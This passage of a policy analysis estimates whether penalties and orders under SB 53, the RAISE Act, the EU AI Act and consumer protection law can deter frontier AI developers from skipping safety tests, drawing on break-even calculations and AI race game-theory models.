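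A new model doesn't always raise revenue immediately. Anthropic reported in its prospectus that it lost about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters to contractual discounts and to price cuts that came with new model versions. The profit on extra sales is also hard to judge. A developer that has already paid for computing capacity can serve new customers cheaply, while one that has to rent more at short notice may keep very little of the added revenue. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on these short-term rentals.

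The direct cost of testing is probably much smaller than the cost of waiting. Suppose a test takes 50 people two weeks, and each person costs the company $1 million a year in pay, stock and equipment. The test then costs about $2 million. If the developer can run the test while it prepares the release in other ways, skipping it saves only that $2 million, and a $3 million fine could be enough to deter a breach. If the release has to wait for the result, the two-week delay costs another $192 million on the earlier assumptions.

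A developer may also want to skip a test to avoid a result that would delay its model. If the test has a 10% chance of revealing a danger that takes four weeks to fix, skipping it avoids an expected delay of 0.4 weeks, worth about $38 million. For the public, this is a particularly bad reason to skip a test, because a test is most valuable when it is most likely to delay the model.

The table gives the break-even probability for each combination of gain and fine. "Never" means the breach would be profitable even if the company were certain to be fined.

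| What the developer gains | $1 million fine | $3 million fine | $10 million fine | $1.5 billion fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000: skipping a document | 20% | 7% | 2% | 0.01% |
| $2 million: skipping a test that delays nothing | Never | 67% | 20% | 0.1% |
| $14 million: a week's earlier release, at a 15% margin | Never | Never | Never | 1% |
| $96 million: a week's earlier release, counting all extra revenue | Never | Never | Never | 6% |
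| $415 million: a week of all Anthropic's recent growth | Never | Never | Never | 28% |

Revenue does matter in one way, because a 10% rise in revenue is worth more to a company that sells more. A larger AI business therefore gains more from each week it saves, and a fixed penalty deters less as the industry grows. When California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, Anthropic took about an hour and a half to earn $1 million. A year later it took eight minutes. The cost of preparing a document has presumably not risen nearly as fast.

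### How the number of violations changes the total

All of these figures assume one violation, but the state laws don't specify how to count violations. Suppose a developer releases six models in a year. It skips four tests that its framework requires for each model, then falsely claims in each model's transparency report that it ran them. Each model is on the market for 60 days before the developer runs the missing tests.

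If a court treats the whole year as a single failure to follow the framework, the maximum penalty in California is $1 million. If it counts each model separately, the maximum is $6 million, and if it counts each skipped test, $24 million. The six false reports could add another $6 million. If the court counts every day that each model was available, the maximum rises to $360 million. If it counts every skipped test on every day, the maximum is $1.44 billion, nearly as much as the maximum EU fine for a company with $50 billion in turnover.

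If the developer gained $96 million from each early release, it gained $577 million in all. The penalty would exceed this only on the largest count, and then the break-even probability would be 40%. So to deter the developer, an attorney general would need both an ambitious reading of the statute and a good chance of winning.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) account of the final bill fits the smaller counts of violations better. The committee's staff listed failing to publish or send a document as a punishable act, which is most naturally one violation, however long the document is missing. They also wrote that SB 53 caps liability at $1 million, as if a case would normally involve one violation, although the bill sets that cap per violation. This is a loose staff summary, and a court could easily read the statute differently.

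From 2028, when Illinois starts requiring a framework, a developer that skips a single test could break the laws of California, New York and Illinois and face penalties in all three. The maximum penalties add up to $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one, still far below $96 million.

State attorneys general have obtained much larger sums from technology companies under other laws. In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle their claims over teenagers' mental health, and it recorded a charge of $9.89 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). That is 3.8% of Meta's annualised revenue, more than the 3% that the EU AI Act allows. But a social media company can affect millions of teenagers, and many states can sue over it. A skipped test may have no identifiable victim, so one state suing over one test is unlikely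 to obtain a similar sum.

### How likely is a sanction?

There are too few cases under the testing laws to estimate how likely a breach is to be penalized, so the best available evidence comes from other kinds of hidden corporate wrongdoing. *Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) estimated that a cartel in the United States had at most a 13% to 17% chance of being caught in a given year. The estimate is an upper limit because the data covered only cartels that the authorities eventually caught. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) concluded that only about a third of frauds at large American companies normally come to light. It drew on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, whose clients had to hire new auditors with good reason to look for old frauds.

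If a developer has a 15% chance of being fined for a breach, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $150,000, which is not quite enough to deter it from skipping the $200,000 document. A $1.5 billion fine has an expected cost of $225 million, which is enough to deter the breach that saves $96 million but not the one that saves $415 million. If the chance of being fined were one in three, the expected cost would be $500 million, which is enough to deter both breaches.

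These probabilities may not apply to AI developers. A cartel needs several companies, any of which may confess in return for lenient treatment. It can also last for years, and a 15% yearly chance of detection adds up to 62% over six years. Fraud costs investors money, which gives them a reason to look for it. A skipped safety test usually harms nobody, and the only evidence may be a few internal messages.

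On the other hand, there are only a few large developers, and each must publish a framework and a report on every new frontier model. An employee, journalist or outside researcher can compare the two. Whistleblowers and the Illinois audits may reveal other breaches. The chance of discovering a serious breach may well be higher for AI developers than for cartels.

But a discovered breach leads to a penalty only if California's attorney general takes the case. Stanford Law School points out that the office also handles consumer protection, antitrust, environmental law and civil rights.

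The probability of a penalty also differs greatly between breaches. Anyone can see that a company has failed to publish its framework, so a penalty might be close to 100% certain if the attorney general chooses to enforce the law. A skipped internal test is much harder to detect, yet skipping it may save $96 million, compared with $200,000 for not publishing the framework. The existing caps could therefore work well for making companies publish documents but badly for making them do what the documents promise.

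Courts and regulators also seldom impose the maximum. Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta a record €1.2 billion in 2023 under the EU's privacy law, about 1% of Meta's revenue in the previous year, although the law allowed 4%. If a court imposed a quarter of California's maximum, the break-even probability for the skipped document would rise from 20% to 80%. With a quarter of the EU maximum, the break-even probability for releasing a week earlier would rise from about 6% to 26%. The reduction therefore matters much more for the state laws, because their maximum penalties exceed the savings from a breach by a smaller margin.

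### Other penalty designs

Legislators have considered several larger penalties. The next table applies each to the developer that gains $96 million by releasing a model a week early.

| Design | Maximum in the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | $1 million | Never |
| New York and Illinois, later violation | $3 million | Never |
| SB 53 before its last amendments | $10 million | Never |
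| New York's original RAISE Act, later violation | $30 million | Never |
| Schatz–Warner bill, one violation lasting 90 days | $22.5 million | Never |
| SB 1047, first violation, if training cost $1 billion | $100 million | 96% |
| SB 1047, later violation, if training cost $1 billion | $300 million | 32% |
| EU AI Act, with turnover of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 6% |

Restoring the original caps in California and New York would not change the result for this breach, but it would matter for smaller ones. A $10 million fine could deter a developer from skipping the $2 million test if the chance of being fined were above 20%. A $1 million fine could not, even if it were certain.

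SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the penalty for later violations at 30%. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these penalties among the bill's most controversial provisions. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximums were at least $10 million and $30 million, the same as New York's original ones. The table assumes a training cost of $1 billion.

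This design has the advantage that the penalty grows with the model. But training cost isn't a very good measure of what a developer gains by breaking the law. Two models might each bring in $96 million a week, though one cost $200 million to train and the other $2 billion. Releasing either one a week early would gain its developer the same amount, but the maximum fine would be ten times larger for the second. Developers that find cheaper ways to train equally capable models would also face smaller fines.

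The California committee describes SB 1047's penalties as applying when a model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. On that description, the developer in the example might have owed nothing for skipping a test if no such harm or risk resulted. SB 53's penalty is much smaller, but the state can seek it before anyone is hurt.

The bill by US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would set a penalty of $250,000 per violation per day. A one-week breach would lead to a penalty of $1.75 million. If the developer released the model and didn't run a missing test for 90 days, the penalty would be $22.5 million, or $112.5 million if it skipped five tests. The break-even probability in the five-test case would be about 85%. A daily penalty settles one question that the state laws leave open, and gives a developer that has already broken the law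 a reason to run the test quickly. It is less useful against a developer that wants to be first by a few days and plans to test immediately afterwards.

A cap set as a percentage of turnover works best in the example, mostly because the percentage is large. A cap of 0.1% would be $50 million for the same company and would not deter the breach either. Legislators do not have to amend a percentage as the industry grows, which is an advantage, but it can produce a maximum fine far out of proportion to the breach. Alphabet's maximum would be about $15 billion, yet a week's delay to a new AI model would not cost it 10% of its revenue, because most of that revenue comes from advertising and other services.

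### Why legislators lowered the caps

Amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California committee describes the amendments as addressing opponents' concerns, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. The amendments also replaced several tiers of penalties with a single cap, so the same maximum applies to a late incident report and to a deliberately skipped weapons test.

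The same round of changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Audits would probably have strengthened deterrence by making penalties for breaches more likely. Suppose that a skipped test would have had a 30% chance of leading to a penalty with audits and has a 10% chance without them. The expected penalty then fell thirtyfold, from $3 million under the earlier bill to $100,000 under the final one, while the maximum penalty fell tenfold.

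Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after objecting that it covered models according to their size and cost, and not according to whether people used them in risky settings. The size of the bill's penalties had little to do with his decision, and he wrote in his veto message that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". But the working group he then appointed recommended transparency and incident reporting, and SB 53 followed this lighter approach. A legislator who sees the law mainly as a way to get companies to publish information might reasonably consider $1 million enough, since publishing it costs companies little.

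Anthropic supported SB 53. It told the committee that without such a law, developers could have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and it listed monetary penalties among the ways the bill would hold companies to their commitments. Anthropic's argument depends on rivals expecting to lose more from a breach than they gain. This is plausible for a duty to publish documents, but much less plausible for a duty to run a test that delays a release, unless something besides the fine also deters them.

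The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which wanted further amendments, thought that even $1 million was too much. They objected that a company could owe it for a "possible paperwork error" and that the bill might punish developers who had acted in good faith. They have a point about small mistakes, since a $1 million penalty for a missing web page could be many times what the company saved. But a court can impose less than the maximum for a minor violation, and a lower cap also limits what it can impose for a serious one. The tiers that the amendments removed would have been a better way to protect companies from excessive fines for paperwork than lowering the cap for every violation.

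The trade groups also asked for a right to cure, which would give a company at least 60 days to correct a violation and avoid a penalty. This would be harmless for a missing document, because the public would still get the document, but it would seriously weaken a rule about what a developer must do before release. The developer in the example could release its model a week early, wait for the attorney general to complain, run the missing test within 60 days, and keep the $96 million. SB 53 as enacted contains no right to cure.

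## Orders to halt, restrict or withdraw a model

An order that keeps a model off the market takes away the revenue that the developer broke the law to get. Unlike a fixed penalty, such an order costs the developer more when the model is more valuable. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine it for refusing. The state testing laws give attorneys general no such power, so they would have to rely on older, more general laws.

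### The cost of a 30-day block

The developer in the earlier examples has $50 billion of annualised revenue, of which 20% is assumed to come from the EU. If a regulator blocks all its models there for 30 days, the developer loses all its EU revenue for those 30 days. If the regulator blocks only the newest model, customers can go back to the previous one, and the developer loses only the 10% of revenue that the new model added.

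| What the regulator blocks | Revenue lost in 30 days | Multiple of a $1 million penalty | Multiple of a 3% fine ($1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model, worldwide | $4.1 billion | 4,110 | 2.7 |
| Every model, EU only | $822 million | 822 | 0.55 |
| Newest model, worldwide | $411 million | 411 | 0.27 |
| Newest model, EU only | $82 million | 82 | 0.05 |

The lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue. At a 15% margin, the lost profit in the last row would be about $12 million. But a developer that has already paid for its computing capacity saves little when customers leave, and some of those customers may never come back.

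This developer gained $96 million by skipping a week of tests. If it expects a worldwide 30-day block on the new model whenever it is caught, it breaks even at a 23% chance of being caught. That figure is the seven days gained divided by the thirty days lost, so it doesn't depend on how much the model earns. Officials therefore don't need to estimate the developer's gain in dollars, as they would to set a fine.

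A block in the EU alone is a much weaker deterrent. Losing 20% of the new model's sales for 30 days is equivalent to losing all of them for six days, which is less than the seven days the developer gained. Even if the EU block were certain to be imposed, it would have to last more than 35 days to deter this breach. It would have to last 150 days to match the worldwide block.

### The European Commission's powers

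The European Commission would normally start by requesting documents and information from the provider under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act. If these don't settle whether the provider has complied, the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Before any evaluation, it must consult a board of member state representatives. Its request for access to the model must give reasons and a deadline.

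The European Commission's *Article 93* then lists three kinds of measures that the Commission may request where "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- safeguards against a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about one;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

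The first item omits Article 55, which requires providers to test models with systemic risk. If a provider skipped its tests, the Commission might therefore have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern before it could ask for safeguards. It could also try to restrict the model directly, since the third item doesn't require an evaluation. The recital reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* supports this reading, because it describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce providers' obligations in general.

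Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products that customers already have. A company that runs a model on its own computers can do both by switching the model off. If it has published the model's weights, it can't retrieve the copies people have downloaded. Withdrawal and recall also don't clearly cover a model that a developer uses only internally, although some of the most dangerous testing happens before release.

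The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The Commission must state its exact grounds and explain how to appeal, and it must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the provider afterwards. A provider can also ask the EU courts to annul a binding decision.

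But Article 93 does not let the Commission switch off a model directly. If a provider refuses to comply, the Commission's main sanction under the Act is the Article 101 fine. For the developer in the example, the maximum fine equals about 55 days of EU revenue. If the Commission wanted every model withdrawn for a year, the developer might lose less money by refusing and paying the fine once. The Commission could try to fine it again for continuing to refuse, but Article 101 sets no daily fine.

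### What the state testing laws authorise

The penalty clauses of all three state laws, including the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, authorize only monetary penalties. SB 53 makes injunctions available only to whistleblowers.

New York's original bill, published by the State Senate as S. 6953-B, prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. The amended RAISE Act contains neither provision. Removing the power to stop a release may matter more than the 90% cut in maximum penalties for which the amendment is best known.

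The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the original bill gave the attorney general too much discretion to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. The standard was vague, but the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge to issue an injunction.

New York and Illinois prohibit a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the administrative costs. Neither law makes filing depend on whether the model is safe, although the requirement resembles a licence. Under the New York State Senate's amended text, a developer that ignored the requirement for a year would owe only $365,000 plus its share of the costs.

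All three laws preserve remedies under other law, so an attorney general who wants to stop a model can still use consumer protection or public nuisance law.

### Consumer protection law

California's unfair competition law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and the state needs to prove only one of the three. To prove a practice unlawful, it must show that the company broke another law in the course of business, and that law could be SB 53. The clause preserving other remedies makes it harder for a developer to argue that the legislature chose a capped penalty as the only remedy for breaking SB 53.

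To prove a fraudulent practice, the state must show that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone relied on them or lost money. This standard would suit a case against a developer that advertised tests it hadn't run. California courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair, but they often weigh the harm to consumers against the company's reasons for it.

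The penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53. But courts may count violations by the number of people a company misled or the number of times it made a false claim. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. If a million subscribers saw an AI developer's false safety claim and a court counted each of them as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion.

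The law also lets a court issue an injunction. Intentionally violating one costs up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so 90 days of disobedience would add at most $540,000. Contempt of court is the greater threat. A judge can jail someone who is able to do what the court ordered but refuses, and hold them until they do it. This may deter an executive who would willingly let the company pay $540,000.

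New York's attorney general can sue to stop unfair, deceptive or abusive acts, including those a company is "about to engage in", according to bill text published by the New York State Senate. That wording could allow a suit before a model's release. According to Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment*, the attorney general must normally give ten calendar days' notice but can skip it when seeking preliminary relief if notice would not be in the public interest. Illinois's attorney general can seek injunctions under that state's consumer fraud law.

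### Public nuisance

To prove a public nuisance in California, the state must show that a company substantially and unreasonably interfered with public health, safety or the use of property, and that this affected a community or a considerable number of people. It must also show that the company's conduct was a substantial cause. A court can then order the company to abate the nuisance, which means removing the danger or paying for its removal. The state doesn't need a statute that specifically prohibited the conduct.

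The state would have a weak nuisance case if a developer had only skipped a test, because it would have to show that the untested model actually endangered the public. Its case would be much stronger if the model had broken into other companies' computers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, combines a nuisance claim with one under the unfair competition law. According to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct. The amount has no fixed cap, but as calculated earlier, taking back the gain isn't enough to deter a breach that often goes undetected.

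Nuisance suits can produce large sums, but slowly. Californian local governments began a lawsuit over lead paint in 2000, and three manufacturers settled it for $305 million in 2019. Courts differ over how far nuisance law reaches. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a company's marketing of opioids.

### Federal Trade Commission orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, it must show that a company made a misleading claim that mattered to reasonable consumers. To prove unfairness, it must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

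The FTC usually can't collect a civil penalty for a company's first deceptive or unfair practice. It often negotiates a consent order instead, in which the company agrees to rules that typically last 20 years. Breaking the order can cost more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation. In 2012 Facebook accepted a privacy order that required regular outside assessments. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue in the previous year, to settle claims that it had broken the order. The order evidently didn't make Facebook comply, but it allowed a penalty far larger than any in the state testing laws.

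Some consent orders have also required companies to delete models. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models it had built from customers' photos. In 2022 WW International settled a case over its children's weight-loss app by agreeing to delete algorithms built from data it had collected without parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete facial recognition data and models, and not to use the technology for security surveillance for five years.

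Deleting a frontier model that cost $1 billion to train would cost the developer as much as a thousand maximum penalties in California, before counting lost sales. But the deletion orders against Everalbum and WW are poor precedents for a skipped test, because those companies had built their models from data they shouldn't have used. A developer that skips a test may have trained its model lawfully, so it would make more sense to withhold the model until the developer has run the test.

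The FTC's willingness to use orders also depends on who runs it. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can remove FTC commissioners at will (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### Whether officials would use a drastic order

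Blocking a widely used model hurts people who did nothing wrong, such as programmers, doctors and companies whose products depend on it. They will complain to politicians, and a regulator that expects this may never issue the order. If the developer in the example thinks a breach has a 1% chance of leading to a worldwide block on all its models, the expected cost is $41 million, which is less than the $96 million it gains by releasing early. A 10% chance of a 3% fine would have an expected cost of $150 million and would deter the breach.

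Events in June 2026 give this argument some support, but they also show that governments sometimes use drastic orders. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The department used export controls, not a testing law. The reported reason for the order was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

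Soon after the order, a legal technology company sued the government, and four House members from both parties demanded to know the order's legal basis. The department restored Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later.

Anthropic earned about $127 million a day that quarter. If the two models brought in 10% of this, 18 days without them cost about $230 million, or 230 times California's maximum penalty. The order also changed companies' behaviour. Anthropic's chief executive had refused to withdraw the models voluntarily, but Lau and colleagues report that the company later added a safeguard against the jailbreak. OpenAI had planned a normal release of GPT-5.6 but limited it to vetted organisations at the White House's request.

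It is less clear that the order would deter a developer from skipping tests. A sanction deters a particular breach only if companies that commit it are more likely to be sanctioned than companies that don't. Officials at first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could get around its safeguards, which security experts said might be impossible. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). If even careful developers can expect a block, they have a reason to delay releases but little extra reason to run any particular test.

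The Institute for Law & AI called the order a de facto licensing regime and argued that Congress urgently needed to pass a statute. The five senators who signed the letter wanted published standards and a way for companies to appeal. Both would make the orders fairer and a stronger deterrent, because a developer would know what it had to do to avoid one.

### Narrower orders

A regulator has options between a small fine and a worldwide shutdown. It could ask a court to make the developer accept an outside monitor, run a missing test, or delay its next release. These orders would harm users less than a shutdown, so officials should be more willing to seek them and judges more willing to grant them.

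California law gives this argument some support. When a statute provides for injunctions and a public agency shows that it will probably win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. But if the defendant shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, the judge must compare the actual harms on both sides. A developer could easily show such harm from a worldwide shutdown, but would have much more trouble showing it from two weeks of testing.

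Suppose a court is ten times more likely to delay one model than to block them all. If the chance of a 30-day worldwide delay to the new model is 30%, the expected cost is $123 million, enough to deter the $96 million breach. The chance of a full shutdown is then 3%, and its expected cost is also $123 million. The narrower order therefore deters equally well in this example, and it does much less harm to users when a regulator issues it.

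A monitor who costs $5 million a year might raise the chance of discovering the next skipped test from 10% to 50%, but wouldn't directly deter a developer that could gain $96 million from the breach. Better detection is valuable only if the next discovery leads to a serious sanction. With a $1 million cap, the expected penalty would rise from $100,000 to $500,000, and the breach would still be profitable.

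An order to delay a model may also come too late. Under SB 53, a developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases a model, so the attorney general may not learn of a skipped test until the model is in use. The remaining options are to withdraw that model or delay the next one. Delaying the next one is less disruptive and still holds up a release the developer cares about.

### Anthropic's proposal for a federal power

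Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposes a federal law that would require independent evaluations of the most capable models and set civil penalties that rise with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue. It also offers several options for how a government agency could block or deter dangerous models.

Under the main option, an agency could act if a developer failed to publish a required report or complete an independent evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, biased or not given enough time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could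 require the agency to go to court and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. If a danger were imminent, the agency could impose a temporary order that would lapse unless a court upheld it.

This would deter skipped tests better than the state laws do, because a developer that skipped one could lose its next release. It would also avoid some of the problems of the June export order, since the grounds for a block would be public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's rival proposal cannot block a release. A bipartisan draft bill in the House would impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which would take 96 days to match the gain in the example.

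By October Anthropic was lobbying for a bill based on its framework. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* emphasises that the government could block a model only if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and questions whether this would be enough to keep AI under control. The government could act before any harm occurred, but the threshold would exclude many smaller harms, such as a cyberattack that did $200 million of damage. The article also points out that the bill would effectively make the Commerce Department, which issued the June order, the only agency able to stop a model.

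Some critics distrust Anthropic's motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already accused the company of using fears about AI to win regulation that would favour it over competitors. The proposal would apply to Anthropic too, and it exempts developers with less than $500 million of yearly AI revenue unless they spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. Still, a company that already runs extensive tests would spend less to meet the new duties than a rival that doesn't.

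Federal law might also replace stronger state laws. Anthropic has asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passes a rigorous federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). The House draft would suspend state laws on model development for three years.

The proposal's greatest practical weakness is that it depends on evaluators. If the agency can't act on its own view of the risk, a developer that finds a lenient but qualified evaluator may avoid having its model blocked. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best ones at random, but acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly criticizes OpenAI's plan for relying on institutions that mostly haven't been built. Until they exist, an agency could reliably punish a developer for not filing a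 report, but would struggle to stop a dangerous model if its paperwork was complete.

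## Models of competition between developers

A developer that releases a model a week early earns a week of extra revenue, and it may also gain a lead over its rivals. In a race, then, Becker's condition needs another term. The expected sanction has to exceed the revenue from the earlier release plus the value of a better chance of leading:

p × f > g + Δq × L

Here Δq is the increase in the developer's chance of becoming the market leader, and L is the value of leading. The same term applies when a developer's rivals are skipping tests, because running its own test would lower its chance of leading.

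*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal developers competing for a commercial prize, where a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. At that rate, a one-week head start raises its chance of winning from 33.3% to about 33.7%. If the prize is worth $100 billion, the increase is worth about $390 million, four times the $96 million of extra revenue in the earlier example. With both gains included, the break-even probability for a $1.5 billion fine rises from 6% to 32%.

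Nobody has measured these quantities. Gan chose the value 2.5 so that the model would reproduce an assumed speed of research, and the $100 billion is illustrative. But if the prize is anywhere near that large, a tiny change in the chance of winning it is worth far more than the state penalties.

### Why racing developers cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That team's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. If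 e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it now faces an extra ε of disaster risk. It stops cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

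s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity (e) is 0.5 instead, two teams choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues don't include a fine in their model, but one is easy to add. Suppose that, whether or not it wins, a team expects to pay F if it takes no precautions and proportionately less if it takes some, where F is a fraction of the value of winning. The two teams with an enmity of 1 then choose a safety level of 0.5 + F. If winning is worth $100 billion, the expected penalty would have to be $50 billion to make them completely safe. An expected penalty of $1 million would raise the safety level by only 0.00001.

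In this race, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. This seems to count against laws that make developers publish what their models can do, but the teams in this model choose only once, so they can't respond to what they learn. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. In that model, secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. Its setup seems more realistic, because AI developers release models every few months and follow each other's releases closely.

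### When punishment helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy whoever is doing best. In its model, developers compete over a number of rounds for a large prize and earn a small benefit in each round. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers pay nothing and move at a higher speed, s, but risk a setback that wipes out what they have earned. In any round, a regulator may catch an unsafe developer, who then earns nothing for that round.

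If the prize is close, the result depends on the probability of a setback. When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, there are three zones:

| Probability of a setback | What is best for developers as a group | What developers end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |

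Regulation is useful only in the middle zone. Above it, developers are careful out of self-interest, and below it, regulation slows development that benefits them as a group. This last conclusion may not hold for the public, because welfare in the model is the developers' average payoff, and a release that is a good gamble for them could still be a terrible one for everyone else.

The chance of being caught makes little difference when the prize is close. In the main example, the prize is worth 10,000 and takes a safe developer 100 rounds to reach, an average of 100 per round. The ordinary benefit is only 4 per round, so the risk of losing it gives a developer no reason to slow down. If the prize is a million rounds away, the ordinary benefit matters more than the prize, and a good chance of being caught makes unsafe developers rare. Whether a modest fine works may therefore depend on how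 soon developers think someone will win.

Slowing down unsafe developers works better. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds safe developers who punish unsafe rivals, for example by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them. Punishment slows both the unsafe developer and the punisher. In the middle zone it makes unsafe development less common, especially if it slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little. A punishment that stops the rival completely can work throughout this zone, even if the punisher has to stop too.

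Punishment also slows down safe developers, and in the low-risk zone it can suppress fast development that would have left developers better off. Rewards that speed up safe developers avoid the second problem, but in the middle zone they usually work no better than punishment. For AI laws, these results favour an order that delays a developer's next model over a fine of a few hours' revenue.

An experiment with human players also suggests that the rival's behaviour matters more than the size of the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a game in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices were faster and paid more immediately, but they raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants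 chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. They were much more likely to choose it just after their opponent had done so, and also more likely to choose it when they were behind.

The setback resembles an expected penalty, so this is weak evidence that raising penalties may do less than assuring each developer that its rivals are being careful. The researchers found the pattern in exploratory analyses of 338 people after the effects they had predicted failed to appear, and a company's board advised by lawyers might respond to penalties quite differently.

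### Models with audits and fines

Some recent models describe enforcement in more detail but leave out the race. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a company's other losses to the fine in Becker's condition. It also calculates how likely an auditor is to find a fault. If an auditor inspects eight of a company's 20 safety controls and spots 80% of the faults in those eight, the chance of finding a particular fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three yearly audits. An Illinois audit that sampled a developer's commitments this way could easily miss a skipped test in the first year.

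*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models one AI company that must remove people's data from its model and one auditor who checks whether it has. A company that fails the audit pays a fine and must still remove the data, which may make its model less useful. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) models developers, users who decide whether to trust AI systems, and regulators who can impose a fixed loss on developers that break the rules. These models help explain when auditing is worthwhile, but neither includes a developer that breaks a rule to stop a rival from getting ahead.

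### Weak standards and weak penalties

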